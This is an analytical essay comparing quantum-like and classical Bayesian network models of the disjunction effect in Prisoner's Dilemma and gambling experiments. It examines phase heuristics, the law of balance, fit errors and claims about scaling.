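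The formula that halves θC applies when φ exceeds 0.2, which happens in only one of the seven data sets, Shafir and Tversky's game, where φ is about 0.245. Halving θC lowers the predicted defection rate there from 0.83 to 0.641 and the error from 32% to 1.7%. One of the three formulas therefore exists for a single result, and dropping it would raise the corrected average error from 8.0% to about 12%. A much cruder rule, subtracting 0.13 from every classical prediction, does almost as well as the model without this formula, with an average error of 12.9%, though the 0.13 was chosen to suit the same seven results.

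The gambling study by Broekaert and colleagues is a better test of the heuristic because it was published four years later, so Moreira and Wichert could not have seen its data. The classical network's predictions are closer than the heuristic's for both question orders. From the rounded rates of participants who answered the known-outcome questions first, the heuristic predicts 0.605 for the unknown outcome and the classical network predicts 0.665, against an observed 0.67. For participants who answered the unknown-outcome questions first, the heuristic predicts 0.385 and the classical network predicts 0.615, against an observed 0.70.

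The first of these predictions is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because φ is barely above zero. If the rate after a loss had been 0.72 instead of 0.73, φ would have been negative, the phase would have switched to π, and the prediction would have dropped from 0.605 to 0.34.

### The law of balance and the law of maximum uncertainty

In the 2020 revision, Wichert and colleagues try to remove both the tuned thresholds and the sensitivity to the phase. They argue that dividing scores by their total makes sense for classical probabilities, but that it is unclear what it means to rescale interference terms in this way. Their law of balance makes the division unnecessary. Each answer has its own phase, and the two interference terms have to cancel:

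√(d1·d2)·cos θd = −√(c1·c2)·cos θc,

where d1 and d2 are the probabilities of the two routes to defecting, and c1 and c2 those of the routes to cooperating. Whatever one answer gains, the other loses, so the total is always one. Yukalov and Sornette had already imposed the same condition.

Since a cosine cannot exceed one, the smaller of the two square roots limits the interference for both answers. In Shafir and Tversky's game this limit is 2√(0.015 × 0.08), or 0.069. The defection rate can move at most 0.069 from the classical 0.905, so no phase can produce the observed 0.63.

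The law of maximum uncertainty then selects one value from the permitted interval. It consists of two principles:

- **Principle of entropy.** If the intervals for the two answers do not overlap, take the value closest to 50/50. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is highest for an even split.
- **Mirror principle.** If the intervals overlap, an even split is possible, but Wichert and colleagues say that choosing it would lose the information in the wave. Instead, the answer that is more likely classically receives a probability equal to the largest possible interference term, which is close to the classical probability of the other answer.

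| Study | Permitted interval | Prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Li and Taplin, mean | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Tversky and Shafir | 0.27 to 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 0.20 to 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
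| Lambdin and Burdsal | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Three of the four Prisoner's Dilemma results lie outside the permitted interval. The average fit error over the seven data sets is about 14%, compared with 8.0% for the similarity heuristic, although Wichert and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar. The revision does better on the gambles, where the mirror principle applies, but there it only reproduces the old model's behaviour at θ = π, since both predict roughly one minus the classical probability.

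The revision also introduces a new instability. When the known rates are close together, the intervals begin to overlap at a classical probability of about 0.75. As the classical probability rises past this point, the prediction jumps from about 0.25, under the mirror principle, to about 0.50, under the principle of entropy. Wichert and colleagues test only the average of Li and Taplin's games, which is above the boundary, but the classical probability for the first game is 0.70. The mirror principle therefore predicts a defection rate of 0.30 in that game, half the observed 0.60. Over all seven games, the average error is about 21%, almost twice that of the classical prediction.

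In larger networks, the law of balance can break the independence that makes Bayesian networks useful. In the burglar alarm example, once we know that the alarm has sounded, the probability that a neighbour calls should be 0.9, whether or not there was an earthquake. In the balanced network, not knowing whether there was an earthquake can still change this probability through interference. The effect is negligible with the usual small probabilities of burglary and earthquake, but when Wichert and colleagues raise them to 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, the probability of a call falls to 0.862.

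In the journal's published peer reviews of Wichert and colleagues' paper, one referee raised the main problem with the validation, asking for summary statistics, the uncertainty of the predictions and a comparison with simpler classical models. The referee also remarked that the 2016 heuristic looked closest to the data. The final paper includes sample sizes and acknowledges other explanations of seemingly irrational behaviour. The referee accepted the revision even though its comparison table still has no overall error, measure of uncertainty or column for the classical prediction.

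### Phase rules from other groups

Other researchers have kept the network and replaced the rule for the phase. In 2019, Huang, Yang and Jiang set cos θ equal to minus the "belief entropy", a generalised measure of uncertainty that they compute from the amplitudes. In *A Quantum-like Model for Predicting Human Decisions in the Entangled Social Systems* (2021), Meghdadi, Akbarzadeh-T and Javidan show that this formula can give cosines larger than one, which is impossible for a real angle. They also criticise Moreira and Wichert for building an unexplained heuristic on so few experiments.

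Their own model treats decision-makers as if they were entangled, like particles whose states cannot be described separately, and sets cos θ to minus a measure of that entanglement. They cannot measure entanglement between people, so they compute a quantity from the known response rates and convert it with a formula made of sines and cosines. They used an optimisation algorithm to fit the formula's five coefficients to nine Prisoner's Dilemma and gambling tasks. The formula seems open to the same objection they raise against the 2016 heuristic, particularly because it multiplies its input by 30 and 60 before taking sines and cosines, so small changes in the response rates can change the result a lot.

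Meghdadi and colleagues tested the model on 22 tasks and report that it had the lowest error in each of the three groups of tasks. Seven were Prisoner's Dilemma and gambling studies of the kind used for the fitting. The other 15 were of a kind not used for the fitting, in which participants judged whether a document was relevant to a search query, either alone or after judging another document. The results on these 15 carry more weight, as Meghdadi and colleagues say.

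The same group later compared eight models on the four Prisoner's Dilemma studies and the face experiment in *A quantum-like cognitive approach to modeling human biased selection behavior* (Meghdadi, Akbarzadeh-T and Javidan, 2022). The comparison included another phase rule, by Dai and Deng (2020). The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

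| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Classical network | 18.19 | 6.94 |
| Quantum prospect decision theory | 12.74 | 30.80 |
| Similarity heuristic (2016) | 7.13 | 13.18 |
| Belief entropy (2019) | 9.44 | 12.29 |
| Dai and Deng (2020) | 10.07 | 11.98 |
| Law of balance (2020) | 13.08 | 31.88 |
| Entangled network (2021) | 4.51 | 15.24 |
| Entangled network with bias term (2022) | 3.40 | 5.07 |

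Every quantum-like model predicts the Prisoner's Dilemma results better than the classical network does, but most of the researchers already knew those results when they designed their models. In the face experiment, the classical network predicts better than all of the quantum-like models except the newest. The similarity heuristic predicts attack rates of about 0.23 for wide faces and 0.79 for narrow ones, against observed rates of 0.39 and 0.69. This test has only two results, but neither comes from the experiments that Moreira and Wichert used to set their thresholds.

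The newest model's success on the face data depends on a bias term, which Meghdadi and colleagues based on the deflection of a proton between charged plates. The term is almost zero when the prior is even, so the Prisoner's Dilemma data cannot test it. The published formula adds 0.18 to the predicted attack rate for wide faces and 0.21 for narrow ones, and these two results are the paper's only evidence for the term.

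## Whether a classical Bayesian network can do the same

Much of the case for the quantum-like network rests on a claim of impossibility. Moreira and Wichert say that no choice of parameters allows a classical Bayesian network to reproduce violations of the sure-thing principle, because the network has to obey the law of total probability whatever its parameters are. Their argument has four steps:

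1. In a classical network, the probability of defecting is a weighted average of the probabilities of defecting given each move by the other player.
2. One joint distribution covers all three experimental conditions. The two known rates are its conditional probabilities, and the unknown rate is their average.
3. In Shafir and Tversky's game, the unknown rate of 0.63 is outside the range from 0.84 to 0.97.
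4. Therefore no classical network can produce all three rates.

The weak point is the assumption that a single distribution covers all three conditions; nobody disputes the theorem or the arithmetic. Moreira and Wichert make this assumption, without defending it, when they label the defection rate of participants who learned that the other player had defected as Pr(P2 = Defect | P1 = Defect).

### What the label leaves out

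That label is correct only if learning the other player's move does not change how a person decides. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object that revealing an outcome creates a new distribution. They compare this to the distinction in Pearl's work on causality between conditioning on an event and intervening from outside.

They also show that the sure-thing principle does not follow from the law of total probability. Suppose half of a population would act if they knew the outcome, whichever it was, but not if it were unknown, and the other half would act only if it were unknown. Everyone violates the principle, but 50% act in each of the three conditions, so the law holds.

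Physicists have had the same dispute about the two-slit experiment. Dzhafarov and Kon (2017), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, list Moreira and Wichert's paper among works that say classical probability cannot handle certain findings. They argue that such claims misidentify the random variables. A particle's arrival at the detector is one variable when both slits are open and another when only the left slit is open, and classical probability does not require their probabilities to add up.

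The physicist Leslie Ballentine had proposed a similar solution in 1986, treating the state of the slits as a random event and conditioning on it. Dzhafarov and Kon prefer to treat the state as a label, since an experimenter could leave both slits open for a year and then close one for the next year, with no randomness involved. Khrennikov objected that a classical account would have to introduce unobservable events. Dzhafarov and Kon replied in 2018 that the labels record only which slits are open, which anyone can observe. What an experimenter tells a participant is also observable.

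Jerome Busemeyer, one of the founders of quantum models of cognition, largely accepts this point. According to Dzhafarov and Kon, he told them in 2018 that when he and his colleagues speak of violations of the law, they mean that the probability of an event can depend on which other events are recorded with it, not that the formula itself fails.

### A classical network that fits

A small classical network without the single-distribution assumption reproduces Shafir and Tversky's results exactly. It has three nodes: the other player's move, what the participant is told about it ("defected", "cooperated" or nothing) and the participant's own move. The participant can react only to what they are told, so the table for their move needs three defection rates, which are 0.97, 0.84 and 0.63.

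It also obeys the law of total probability. If the opponent defects half the time and the experimenter informs half of the participants, the defection rate among participants whose opponent defected is 80%, the mean of 97% for informed participants and 63% for uninformed ones. The rate among those whose opponent cooperated is 73.5%, and the overall rate of 76.75% is the average of the two.

The impossibility claim is therefore true only of the two-node network. Moreira and Wichert nearly said so five months later in *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited* (June 2016), a review of quantum models of the disjunction effect. They wrote that one can "always classically explain behavioral results through appropriate conditionalizations", but in the next sentence they repeated that classical models cannot produce the paradoxical results.

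The three-node network doesn't explain why people defect less when they don't know the other player's move. It uses three numbers to match three rates, and could have matched any other three. But the quantum-like network with a free phase also uses three numbers, the phase and the two defection rates when the move is known, so for a single experiment neither model makes a prediction.

### Do fewer parameters count as evidence?

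Moreira and Wichert concluded in *Are quantum-like Bayesian networks more powerful than classical Bayesian networks?* (2018) that a classical network can reproduce the results but needs more variables and parameters. They are right about the variables, but whether it needs more parameters depends on how the quantum-like network gets its phase. A free phase adds one parameter, as does the extra rate in the classical table. The quantum-like network needs fewer parameters only if a single rule sets the phase for many experiments.

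A classical network can be similarly compact if it includes a latent variable that depends on what the participant has learned. Adding a latent variable to the two-node network doesn't help if a single distribution covers every condition, because the predicted rate in the unknown condition is still an average of the rates in the known conditions.

Suppose, for example, that people who do not know the outcome have a 0.24 chance of holding back in every experiment, by cooperating in the game or declining the second gamble. Otherwise, they defect or accept the gamble at the average of the two known rates. The predicted unknown rate is then 0.76 times the classical prediction. That gives 0.69 for Shafir and Tversky's game, where the observed rate was 0.63, and 0.665 for Busemeyer and colleagues' game, where it was 0.66. The fit is poor for Tversky and Shafir's gamble, where the predicted rate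 is 0.48 and the observed rate was 0.37.

The table compares the models on the seven data sets that Moreira and Wichert used to compare their model with quantum prospect decision theory. The data sets contain 21 observed rates, and every model takes 14 of them, the known rates, as inputs.

| Model | Numbers taken from the data | Average fit error for the unknown rates |
|---|---|---|
| Two-node classical network, even prior | 14 | 31.7% |
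| Classical network with a shared chance of holding back | 15 | 11.5% |
| Quantum-like network, similarity heuristic | 16, plus a choice of three formulas | 8.0% |
| Quantum-like network, free phase for each data set | 21 | 1.7% |
| Classical network with a separate rate for uninformed people | 21 | 0% |

The holding-back model is only an illustration, and its value of 0.24 was chosen to fit these results, as were the heuristic's thresholds. But this one shared number reduces the average error from 31.7% to 11.5%, so most of the improvement over the two-node network requires neither amplitudes nor many parameters. The number also has a plain psychological meaning, close to Shafir and Tversky's idea that people are reluctant to think through each possible outcome.

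A model's smaller number of parameters is evidence about how people think only if the model also predicts results that weren't used to build it. If the known rates determined the phase, the heuristic should predict the unknown rate in a new experiment better than simple alternatives do. It did worse than the ordinary classical average on Broekaert and colleagues' gambles, so for now having fewer parameters seems only to make the model a more compact description of the data.

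### Does the network scale?

In their January 2016 paper, Moreira and Wichert say that the quantum-like network "can easily scale to more complex decision scenarios". In the abstract of their June review, they say that the models reviewed, which include their own network, "do not scale well". The two statements are partly compatible. In the review, they still say that the graph makes it easy to add variables, but they acknowledge that the number of phases grows exponentially when many variables are unobserved, and that heuristics for setting the phases can give completely inaccurate results.

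They also say that purely classical models suffer from the same exponential growth in parameters. This is true of a table that lists the probability of every combination of values, but Bayesian networks are largely a way to avoid such tables. In a classical network, twenty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 80 probabilities. The quantum-like network also needs over a million phases, because the same variables have 2^20 combinations of values.

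The similarity heuristic, which is supposed to set these phases automatically, works on one pair of routes at a time. In the 20-variable network, a question about one variable with nothing observed has 524,288 routes to each answer, which form about 137 billion pairs.

A more basic problem appears with only one more variable. A phase is the angle between two arrows, so the phases of different pairs are not independent. For example, three arrows cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. The heuristic computes each pair's phase separately and does not enforce this constraint.

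Suppose someone flips a coin, out of the participant's sight, during Shafir and Tversky's game. The coin has no effect on the game, but it raises the number of routes to each answer from two to four. Two routes that differ only in the coin have proportional probabilities, so the heuristic gives each such pair a phase of π. The other pairs keep the original phase of 2.8057. With these phases, the interference formula gives a score of −1.70 for defecting and −0.13 for cooperating, although these scores are supposed to be squared lengths, which cannot be negative. Because both are negative, dividing by their total still gives positive probabilities, and the predicted defection rate is 0.93, compared with 0.64 without the coin.

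A classical network's prediction would not change, and neither would the quantum-like network's if each route had a single direction that the coin did not affect. So the fault is in computing phases separately for each pair of routes. The two-node experiments could not reveal this because each answer has only one pair of routes.

Moreira and Wichert say they tested only small problems because they could find no data on violations in larger ones. They expect violations to become rarer as decisions become more complex, and give the example of a three-stage gamble, where few people would want to play again after two losses. If they are right, the network's extra machinery is least useful where it takes the most computation. Their expectation also conflicts with the model's behaviour, since they report that interference changes the probabilities more when many variables are unobserved.

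The one larger test uses loan-application records with missing entries from a Dutch financial institution. *The Dutch's Real World Financial Institute*, a 2017 preprint later published in PLOS ONE (2018), states that exact inference is as hard in the quantum-like network as in a classical one, since the number of steps can grow exponentially in both, and that the phases add new free parameters. It argues that a small loss of performance is acceptable for a model that represents highly uncertain decisions much better than a classical network does.

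This test has little bearing on the sure-thing principle. Interference was meant to represent the decision-maker's uncertainty, but a gap in a log means the analyst lacks information that the employee who handled the application may have had. A quantum-like network might still be useful for filling gaps in records, but it would then be competing with classical statistical methods for missing data, and its success would not show how people decide.

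### From probabilities to choices

The networks discussed so far give probabilities of behaviour but don't represent people's goals. An influence diagram adds these to a Bayesian network, with one node for the decision and another for the utility of each outcome. To find an action's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The best choice is the action with the highest expected utility.

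*Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (Moreira and Wichert, 2018) keeps this definition of expected utility and changes only the probabilities, which come from the quantum-like network. *Quantum-like influence diagrams for decision-making* (Moreira, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) develops the approach into a general framework for modelling paradoxical and irrational decisions.

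However, changing the probabilities alone cannot produce a violation. If one action has the higher utility under every outcome, it also has the higher expected utility under any probabilities that apply to both actions. In Pothos and Busemeyer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always yields 5 more than cooperating, so interference in the probability of the other player's move cannot make cooperating the better choice.

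Cooperation can have the higher expected payoff only if the probabilities of the other player's choices depend on the participant's own action. With these payoffs, the other player's defection has to be more than 33 percentage points likelier when the participant defects than when the participant cooperates. For example, if the other player defects 70% of the time when the participant defects and 30% when the participant cooperates, the expected payoff is 15.5 for cooperating and 14.5 for defecting. But this dependence is the quasi-magical belief that Shafir and Tversky described, so an influence diagram that yields cooperation on this basis no longer describes a violation. Such a diagram would also work with ordinary probabilities.

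Choosing the highest expected utility also gives the same answer every time. To predict that 63% of participants defect, the model needs another rule that turns utilities into choice rates.

### Quantum and Markov models

Pothos and Busemeyer's 2009 paper makes a more careful case for quantum models, because it compares a quantum and a classical model built from the same parts. Both models have four states, one for each combination of the other player's move and the participant's own. If the participant knows the other player's move, the two states that include it start with equal weight. Otherwise, all four do. The weights then change over time. Two parameters represent the influence of the payoffs, and a third represents cognitive dissonance, which brings the participant's choice and belief about the other player into agreement.

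The classical version is a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its weights are probabilities, and they change linearly. The starting point for an uninformed participant is the average of the two informed starting points, so the uninformed result must also be the average of the two informed results.

In the quantum version the weights are amplitudes. The uninformed starting point again combines the two informed ones, but squaring the amplitudes at the end adds an interference term. This term appears only if the process mixes states with different moves by the other player, and the dissonance parameter controls that mixing. Without the mixing, the quantum model gives the same average as the Markov model. The process also keeps the total probability at one, so this model avoids the division that makes Moreira and Wichert's network so sensitive to the phase.

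One difficulty with the dynamical model, as Moreira and Wichert point out, is that it uses three parameters for three observed rates. Another is that the matrix that drives the change grows with the number of players, though the number of parameters need not. With ten players and two actions each, the matrix is 1,024 by 1,024. Moreira and Wichert acknowledge that the model's parameters have a basis in psychology that other quantum models lack, and that the psychological meaning of a phase is still unclear.

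The comparison with the Markov model also relies on the assumption behind the original impossibility argument, that uninformed people decide by the same process as informed ones and differ only in their starting point. A Markov model with a separate process for uninformed people could fit the results, but it would need more parameters. Pothos and Busemeyer have shown that one reasonable class of classical models fails where a similar quantum model succeeds, but not that classical probability itself fails.

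### The wider dispute over quantum cognition

Supporters of quantum cognition have better evidence than the disjunction effect. In their review *Quantum Cognition* (2022), Pothos and Busemeyer recommend quantum theory for cases where judgments depend on context, an earlier judgment changes the state of mind, or possibilities interfere. They apply it to several other findings, including how the order of questions affects people's answers.

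Wang and Busemeyer derived an exact prediction about such order effects from the quantum formalism in 2013. If people answer two yes-or-no questions, the probability that the two answers agree should be the same in either order, even if the order changes the answers to each question. Dzhafarov and Kon count this among the approach's significant achievements and agree that classical probability theory does not predict it. They don't consider that a defect, since it does not predict that a die is fair either. They see quantum probability as a special-purpose theory that supplies particular numbers, which anyone has to state and test in the general language of classical probability.

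Moreira and Wichert also cite a 2015 study in which Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin compared a quantum model with a standard model of dynamic inconsistency, where people depart from the choices they had planned. The comparison favoured the quantum model. It used Bayes factors, which penalise flexibility by averaging a model's fit over all its possible parameter values. Moreira and Wichert did not test their own network this way.

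The objection that quantum models are too flexible comes partly from within the field. In their June review, Moreira and Wichert say that the proposed models "are simply overfitting simple decision scenarios". Gelastopoulos and Le Mens make a narrower criticism in a March 2025 working paper, arguing only that a low group rate in the unknown condition is no reason to adopt quantum models. Wichert and colleagues had already moderated their position by 2020, describing quantum cognition as about as promising as other approaches and not necessarily the best.

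When both answers share a phase in the quantum-like network, the rates in the known conditions limit what the rate in the unknown condition can be. This limit is the network's nearest equivalent to Wang and Busemeyer's prediction, and two of the gambling results fall outside it.
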